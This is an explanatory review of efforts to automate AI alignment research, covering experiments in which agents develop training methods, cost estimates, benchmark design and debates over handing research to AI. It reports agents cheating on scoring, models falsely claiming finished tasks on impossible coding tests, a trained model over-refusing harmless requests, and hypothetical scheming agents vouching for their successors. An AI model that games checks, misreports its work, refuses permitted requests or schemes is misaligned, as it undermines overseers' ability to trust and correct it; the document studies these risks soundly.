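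For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. All five could read one another's results.

The score was similar to PGR, except that the upper limit was a perfect result on the benchmark. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each. Neglecting one benchmark therefore lowered the score more than it would have with an ordinary average. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40 per cent instead of 57.

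According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods and excluded them.

The human competitors were 28 researchers who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

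The rules favoured the agents, which could revise their methods after every score, while the people wrote a proposal and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

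In the deception results, the agents' lead over people depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people 20 per cent, but the first figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the second is an average of all the proposals from six researchers. When Anthropic compares the best of each, the agents' method did only 20 per cent better than the top human proposal. The two methods were also similar, in that both trained a model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

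A further test came closer to real use than the April trial. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent worked directly on the large model, so nothing had to carry over from a small one. However, the automated audit that guided its search also produced the final score, and the audit covered only ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to address many more.

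### Starting from an expert's idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the human ideas would make good starting points. They compared 30 new runs, each starting from one researcher's proposal, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They told the agents starting from a proposal to build the method faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. Both groups reached similar scores.

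This doesn't show that human ideas are useless to agents. All 60 runs began with a survey of published research, which is full of human ideas. Chen and colleagues say the only difference was whether a person or an agent set the initial direction. The experts also couldn't watch the experiments and suggest changes, which is much of what a research lead does for a junior colleague.

A smaller test, on jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), measured how varied the agents' search was. Each team of five agents had no human ideas, one shared human idea, or a different human idea for each agent, and each setup ran seven times. Different ideas made the early search more varied, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3. The teams without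 human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Different starting points helped the agents in April but not in August. One likely reason is that the August problems already had well-known solutions. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When a good method is already known, agents lose little by agreeing on it early. In April the existing methods were poor, so it was more useful for some agents to try other approaches.

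The guidance also differed. A vague suggestion in April kept an agent from working on the same thing as the others but left it free to find a method, while the August agents received a complete plan. Some of the gap between the April teams may have been luck, because the April experiment did not repeat each condition as the August one did.

Asking agents directly for original methods had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two more teams that could test a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. These teams matched or beat the ordinary teams on the agents' own benchmarks. In a separate audit, their method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but their method for sycophancy was worse.

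These findings are evidence against one version of the claim that alignment lacks research leads. For well-known failures with good tests, giving the agents a written idea from an experienced researcher had no measurable benefit beyond what they could find by reading and experimenting.

### What an hour of research costs

The April agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour per agent, including the computers that trained the models. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an August agent at about $4 an hour, but that covers only the use of Claude, not the computers. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

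At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of some 150 scored attempts. A researcher who used all eight hours would cost $1,200 for one proposal. A good idea from the agents would cost more than $6, though, since most of their attempts were well below their best. The figures also leave out the cost of the people who built the tests and checked the results.

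Even so, a funder who can't find enough experienced staff can buy this kind of labour immediately, and it looks affordable for problems with a reliable score.

### Choosing the measure

In both experiments, people chose the measure, which was the most important direction they gave. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that it tested the right behaviour.

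When agents were scored on a single benchmark, their gains mostly did not carry over to other tests of the same problem. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on its own benchmark, but on two other tests it closed 2 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 12 per cent. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on average their best methods achieved almost nothing on the others.

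A good measure also has to penalise unwanted side effects. In one run, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a larger model. The highest-scoring version got 48 out of 100, but it was rejected under a rule set in advance because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best version that passed scored 22. Without that rule, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring version, which looked twice as safe partly because it was less willing to help.

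For all ten failures, the reported methods still made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check on general ability used too few questions to rule out a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, so it could not establish Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

A higher score also did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran a separate automated audit of methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner.

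Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to establish a pattern, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. But if the pattern is real, many of the later attempts raised the score without making the model noticeably safer, so a funder would have gained very little by paying for them.

These results fit the claim by Wen and colleagues that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck. They mean finding measures that agents can work towards without overfitting, which is learning the quirks of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. The experiments show that a bad measure can waste a lot of labour. They don't show that evaluation design is already the bottleneck, because neither team compared the benefit of adding an evaluation designer with that of adding an experimenter.

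The claim also applies best to problems where results can be scored. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the April problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation".

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written those submissions to review what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the findings because they weren't public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

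The first question, from researchers at AISI and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model usage and more for experiments.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, and the researchers found a few minor results interesting. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

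The agents mostly went wrong in interpreting their results. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Neither agent started over, and each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

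Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and treated the most serious objections much like the trivial ones. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell from this whether AI can already judge research better than it can carry it out, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

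In this experiment people still chose the problem, but the agents had to choose an approach and judge the results without a score. They chose a reasonable first approach, but lacked the judgement to tell a failed idea from a weak test of a good one. In the April experiment agents could discover such a mistake when a revised version scored higher, but here nothing corrected them.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they declare this as a possible bias. The original authors had far more time and computing power than the agents. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed.

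Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The model found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Before the main runs, the median estimate among 12 of the study's co-authors was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. The agents' engineering was surprising, because nine of the 11 co-authors who made a prediction about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

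The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. It could not use Anthropic's strongest model for this study because the company had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

### Agents that write the tests

If designing evaluations becomes the bottleneck, agents might take over that work too. At Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks for AI research agents and varied how much direction a person gave it (*Aligning Autoresearch*). A useful benchmark has to be hard for current models, so lower model scores are better, as long as the questions are fair. The agent could revise each benchmark over ten rounds, using the scores of models that attempted it and criticism from an AI judge.

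In one benchmark, models judged whether an author's reply answered a reviewer's objection. The table shows how four models scored on the version the procedure selected. The first row is for a different benchmark because the agent had no human direction and chose its own subject.

| Direction from a person | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
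| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

A one-sentence aim made little difference to the scores of three of the four models, while detailed instructions roughly halved the scores of two. The effect was weaker on another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed. Opus 5 scored 84.4 on it with detailed instructions and 90.7 with one sentence.

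Detailed direction therefore helped here, although it had done harm in the April trial runs and made no difference in August. In those experiments, the agents could soon see from a score when a plan was failing, so they gained little from someone else's plan and could do worse by sticking to it. An agent building a benchmark has no such guide. As Li and colleagues note, models may do badly on a test because it is hard or because it is broken, and an agent that aimed only for low scores could make the questions impossible.

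The result without direction comes from a single run, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. The AI model that judged whether the questions were fair had also written them. The detailed instructions came with a list of sources that a person had chosen, so it isn't clear whether the instructions or the list helped.

Li and colleagues also tried giving advice partway through a run. They let an agent work alone for five rounds on a benchmark about faults that spoil a model's training without obvious signs, then split the run in two. One branch continued alone, and the other received a person's comments on its latest results. The branch that received comments produced the harder benchmark. This is only one comparison, but it tests a kind of help that the experts in Chen's experiment and the authors in Kirgis's could not give.

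## Would unlimited AI researchers end the shortage or move it?

Agents that still need a person's comments can save researchers a lot of work, but Leike wants to delegate far more. In *Alignment is not solved*, he proposes leaving the problem of aligning superintelligence to a model that is as good as humans at alignment research and aligned well enough that researchers trust it to do the work properly.

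### Leike's plan

Leike reasons that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI system with the same research ability must be able to as well. He also thinks people can supervise such a system, because alignment research is their own field and they will be able to understand the system's work.

He expects to get there through small improvements to existing models. During 2025, Claude took over nearly all of his team's research coding, most of the reading of transcripts, and standard jobs such as running evaluations. Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet have also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. That is only weak evidence of taste, since MATS found it hard to predict even people's performance from their applications.

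Leike accepts that a shortage of taste could hold the plan back, because nobody knows how to evaluate taste reliably. He suggests writing training examples that demonstrate it. Agents could also try many ideas that a person with taste would rule out. Researchers could then pick out the interesting results and have agents repeat them.

These measures would let people's existing taste guide more research. An expert has to write a good training example only once, and every copy of the model can learn from it. But somebody still has to write the examples and recognise an interesting result. If the experts share a blind spot, every copy may learn it too.

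In late 2025, according to an informal poll that Leike reports, alignment managers would have given up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this suggests that the tools were raising each person's output by roughly 11 to 33 per cent. If people in larger teams duplicate some of each other's work and λ is 0.5, the gain was only 5 to 15 per cent. Agents have improved since then, but these managers were far from having unlimited labour.

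### Labour instead of time

One of Wentworth's critics defended delegation by arguing that if today's alignment researchers could solve the problem given much more time, they could probably also solve it with the help of many AI systems about as capable as people.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an optimistic essay, asks readers to imagine 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, all working at ten times human speed. Within months, they could do far more research than the field has done in its whole history.

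The economists' formula gives a rough check on this, if extra speed counts in full, as extra time does. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 AI researchers would make about four times as much progress as the 600 technical workers counted in 2025, or about 41 times as much if they ran ten times as fast. With λ at 0.2, the faster researchers would still make about 18 times as much, so one year of their work would be worth about 18 years of the field at its 2025 size.

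But faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If experiments take half of a project's time and don't speed up, researchers who think ten times as fast finish the project only 1.8 times as fast. Computing power may also become scarce. In the discussion of *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, one participant pointed out that Anthropic says it needs the most advanced AI systems for its safety research. If that's right, a large workforce of AI researchers would need more and more computing power for its experiments.

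The critic who compared labour with time also said the comparison might fail if the work doesn't divide up well among many agents, or if future alignment research needs such different skills that today's best researchers couldn't assess it. The critic therefore wanted people to do alignment research now, partly to be better placed to automate it later. If that's right, cheap AI labour makes experienced alignment researchers more valuable. The comparison also won't persuade anyone who thinks the field would waste the extra time.

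AI systems could speed up research well before anyone trusts them to take it over. A participant in the discussion of *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* thought that systems that could complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but not come up with interesting ideas, might make safety work five to ten times as fast. Even if AI completed those tasks instantly, they would have to make up 80 per cent of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90 per cent for a tenfold one.

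Another participant doubted that they make up nearly so much. In this participant's view, real alignment requires a person to understand intelligence and agency deeply, and researchers often have to know the details of an experiment to learn anything from it. Leike's report that decisions take up very little of his team's time supports the first participant, at least for the kind of research his team does. The second would say that alignment mostly needs other kinds of work.

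### Using experiments to automate the rest

Carlsmith calls the system that Leike wants an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). It would safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet that standard. So the plan should work if people could have solved the whole problem alone, and it might work even if they couldn't.

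He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before then, agents could carry on without waiting for approval while people reviewed the work and stepped in only when they found a problem. If even a large amount of research at the level of the best human experts isn't enough, he thinks people could either decide never to build superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, which is close to what Soares and Yudkowsky want.

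The difficulty is conceptual alignment research, which people can't check with experiments. Carlsmith would automate empirical research first, then have agents run a huge number of experiments to find out how far people can trust AI with conceptual research.

Some of those experiments would improve how people review research. Agents could test many forms of AI assistance for reviewers, including new ones, to see which help people catch mistakes. Others would examine the AI system that produced the research. Agents could study its internal workings, or test whether habits it learned on tasks people can check carry over to tasks people can't check.

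Carlsmith doesn't assume that this will be enough. He gives the example of a large team of untrained online workers evaluating a new paper on string theory. Dividing the job into small pieces, or letting the workers listen to AI systems debate the paper, probably wouldn't help them much. Alignment researchers would be in a much better position if the work they were judging was no better than the best human work in their own field.

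He also takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies want AI that can design products, plan business strategies and look for cures for cancer. These tasks involve work that is hard to evaluate, so companies will pay to solve many of the same problems. But the solutions may arrive only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, leaving little time for alignment.

One of Carlsmith's readers thought making AI more capable might always be easier to automate than making it aligned. Developers can eventually judge capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure. For alignment, they have to rely on human judgement, and some failures would be permanent. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible. If so, cheap AI labour could leave alignment further behind capabilities, even while it helps alignment researchers.

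### Ideas that nobody proposes

Another reader argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking more than Carlsmith's distinction suggests. The reader had found two figures, about one and ten milliseconds, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers in the brain. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. To explain the difference, somebody has to suspect that one experiment measured something else, in this case how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two nerve cells.

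Carlsmith accepted that this takes conceptual thinking, but he classifies research by how people evaluate it. Once an AI system suggests the explanation, people can look for experiments to test it, so he would count the example as empirical research. He expects companies to want AI that is good at such research.

The reader then asked how anyone would know that an AI system had not missed something. People can usually check whether a gap that the system points out in a paper is real, but they have no similar check when it reports that nothing is missing. This also limits Leike's approach of having agents try many ideas and filtering the results, because a filter can only choose among the ideas that agents propose. In Carlsmith's view, the difficulty isn't unique to alignment, since a company that asks for a better model design also faces it. But the company can see whether its new model is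 an improvement and loses little if it never hears about a better design, whereas an idea missing from a safety argument could be the reason the system is dangerous.

AI might also work out how to check AI research. In the discussion of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth compared this to the ignorant client from his comedy sketch hiring a second expert to check the first. He said she would be no better at judging the second expert and should sit down and draw some lines herself. Carlsmith's approach avoids this problem when researchers already know the right answer, because they can see directly whether a way of checking works. They would still have to decide whether it will work where nobody knows the answer.

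Another of Carlsmith's readers worried that it was unclear which alignment work people must finish before they have an alignment MVP and which they can leave to the MVP. Carlsmith answered that readers could assume the MVP has to be ready for full hand-off. That assumption makes the plan clearer but more demanding, because people would need to trust the MVP's long-term plans as well as its experiments.

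### How honest agents could mislead their developers

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. They describe a series of agents, each of which helps people decide whether the next is safe. Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent. An agent deployed by mistake would then help assess its successor.

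Nobody can safely measure a very capable system's alignment directly, so each assessment depends on judging indirect evidence, such as the results of honesty tests. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and agents that learn from people's verdicts will learn the mistakes too. Experts can also be wrong together, as when many 19th-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could recover because later experiments exposed the error, but a developer that wrongly deploys a dangerous system may not get the chance to recover.

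When developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than those in human research, especially if reviewers have to hurry through large amounts of the agents' work.

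Current agents make many errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time. These tests were designed to tempt models into cheating, so the rates don't apply to ordinary research. People can still catch most such behaviour, but the argument is about later, harder tasks. No experiment has yet compared the number of errors reviewers miss in agents' alignment research with the number they miss in similar human work.

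### Ten findings that share an assumption

Even if every finding is sound, a developer can reach the wrong conclusion by treating related findings as independent evidence. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, reviewers share biases, and papers often use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI systems acquire their characters.

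Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is safe, and each of ten findings would, on its own, double those odds. If the findings are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), a probability of 99.9 per cent. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and are really the same piece of evidence, the odds double only once, to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. A developer who wrongly treated them as independent would put the chance of danger at about one in 1,000 instead of one in three.

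Real evidence would usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure of the shared assumption. If it is true, the ten findings are independent, and if it is false, they reveal nothing and the odds stay even. The probability that the system is safe is then:

0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.9%

A million more findings of the same kind could raise this figure only to 95 per cent. But if the developer tested the assumption and became 99 per cent sure of it, the original ten findings would raise the figure to 99.4 per cent. So unlimited labour on the usual experiments adds almost nothing, while one good test of the assumption removes most of the remaining risk. Agents could help run that test, but only after somebody has noticed the assumption.

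This may be difficult, because groups of papers can be related even when no two of them appear to be. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the developer would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers could score this set by how well another agent can use it to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers would have less to read, but a mistake that ran through the original research could pass into the new studies.

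### Would people trust the results too much?

One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary thought they had exaggerated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people already trust work less when they have delegated it. If they noticed some errors in AI research, they would assume there were others and give the research less weight. Millions of AI papers might then be worth only as much as thousands of human ones.

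If this is right, the main harm from unreliable AI research is lost productivity. A few thousand good papers would still be a lot for a field whose main conferences accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026. But a fixed discount doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. If ten findings share an assumption and so amount to one, each deserves a tenth of its apparent weight, but if 1,000 do, each deserves a thousandth. To choose the right discount, developers would have to know how closely the findings are related, and a company eager to release a product might choose one that is too small.

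An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought part of the problem was more manageable. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for types they have missed. This method could replace some overall judgements about safety with measurements. The engineer acknowledged that it doesn't show how to combine related evidence or whether a test has anything to do with alignment.

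Someone may also need to question how researchers have framed a problem. Another reader gave the example of the models banks used to price mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The models used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how closely the risks were related, so combining their results more carefully wouldn't have helped. In aviation, it took specialists in human behaviour to point out that pilots could misunderstand an autopilot that was working as designed.

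A comment on *Alignment is not solved* similarly argues that science can be reliable even when individual scientists have poor judgement, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relies on copies of one model could lose much of that protection. Researchers also can't isolate the judgement calls and check only those, because agents make dozens of them in routine work, such as deciding what to plot or which patterns to report.

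These objections don't rule out a large AI workforce, but they suggest ways to organise it. A funder could pay for agents from several companies and have them check one another's work. It could also support people from other disciplines to question the agents' assumptions. Models from different companies may still share much of their training data, so using several would reduce the problem but not remove it.

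### Training agents to seek the truth

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to prepare agents for tasks that people judge badly. Developers can train them on similar tasks with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over, or they can divide a hard judgement into easier ones. With the second approach, some pieces will still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't cover how to recombine related pieces.

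*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, by Josh Clymer, proposes a version of the first. It responds to the complaint that people who don't understand a problem will train AI to repeat their own bad ideas. Clymer would have human graders reward agents for how they reach a conclusion, such as whether they respond sensibly to new evidence and identify the important uncertainties. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. He compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving.

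Developers could test whether this works by training agents only on material from 2020 or earlier, then checking whether they rediscover researchers' main findings since then. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar trials, in which agents continue research projects that people have already completed. These trials would be better evidence about judgement than the experiments so far, because Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. But the trials can only include discoveries that people eventually recognised as correct.

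Clymer admits that his method fails if agents are already seriously misaligned, because they might only pretend to seek the truth. In the discussion, a critic said that Clymer had set up a false choice between pretending and aligned agents, because an agent could care about the law today and drift towards other goals after years of independent research, as people sometimes do. Clymer replied that human societies also contain people with conflicting goals and still tend to correct their mistakes over time. The critic doubted that we can learn much about AI from this.

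### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the claim that only the limited abilities of AI hold back alignment research. The most ambitious versions of the plan assume this claim, which the paper labels "big". If it is true, the research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

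The paper argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle, and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity. If it is right, a better model won't help much unless organisations are ready to use it. They would have to prepare in advance, because an organisation that needed six months to get ready could miss half or all of the critical period.

Carlsmith lists several practical obstacles that a more intelligent model wouldn't automatically remove. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can give feedback. Adapting AI to any job takes a lot of tedious effort. Companies might also give alignment too little computing power, money, staff or attention from their leaders. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a 2025 talk at Anthropic, he says that even once people know how to automate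 the research safely, whether they can do enough of it is a separate question. He offers no clever solution to these obstacles and says people just have to make time for the work and do it.

The experiments so far give only limited support to the idea that institutions matter more than intelligence. When Anthropic built good tests and gave its agents plenty of computing power, the agents outperformed experienced researchers, which fits the idea. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions settled on poor conclusions with most of their time and money unspent. Those agents were limited by their own judgement, although an organisation with more experienced supervisors might have noticed the problem sooner.

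### Which decisions would people keep?

Under these views, people would keep different parts of directing research. Leike wants to hand over the choice of problems, the choice of approaches and the judging of results to a model once people have decided that it is trustworthy. Under Carlsmith's plan, people would keep assessing conceptual work until experiments showed that they could rely on AI to do it. If an early system might be scheming, he would use it only temporarily and only for work that people could check very thoroughly, so people would do more of the judging.

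Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the goals, choose research directions and assemble the safety assessment at first. Later, agents would propose new lines of research and even the measures of success, and people would act more like a funding body that evaluates the work it funds. Their argument suggests that people can't yet safely leave it to agents to weigh the evidence, even though people also do this badly. If institutions are the limit, somebody also has to decide who gets the computers, who reviews the work and who can stop a release.

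David Africa, who reviewed the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, divides research into four kinds of work according to how soon AI will take them over (*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, 2026).

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
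| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Agents could take over experimental work by mid-2027, but theory may take longer |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deception well enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles people's output, with no dramatic change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which lines of research matter | Probably the last to go |

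Africa thinks most of the research programmes he considered are stuck on the third kind, since three out of five, by their own account, haven't found the right precise questions. He admits there is little numerical evidence about how well AI can do this work. Automation could come sooner if there were a better way to check claims about alignment, or if taste turned out to be mostly a matter of searching through enough possibilities, which Leike's approach of making many attempts would exploit.

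If AI makes research ideas easy to carry out, good direction becomes more valuable. Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas, and to invest heavily in researchers with taste and in tools that help them do more. This advice would suit a field with only a year or two left, but over a longer period it could worsen the shortage of research leads, because some people develop taste by running experiments for others. Funders who followed it would need another way to develop taste in junior researchers, perhaps by having them direct AI agents and predict the results in advance.
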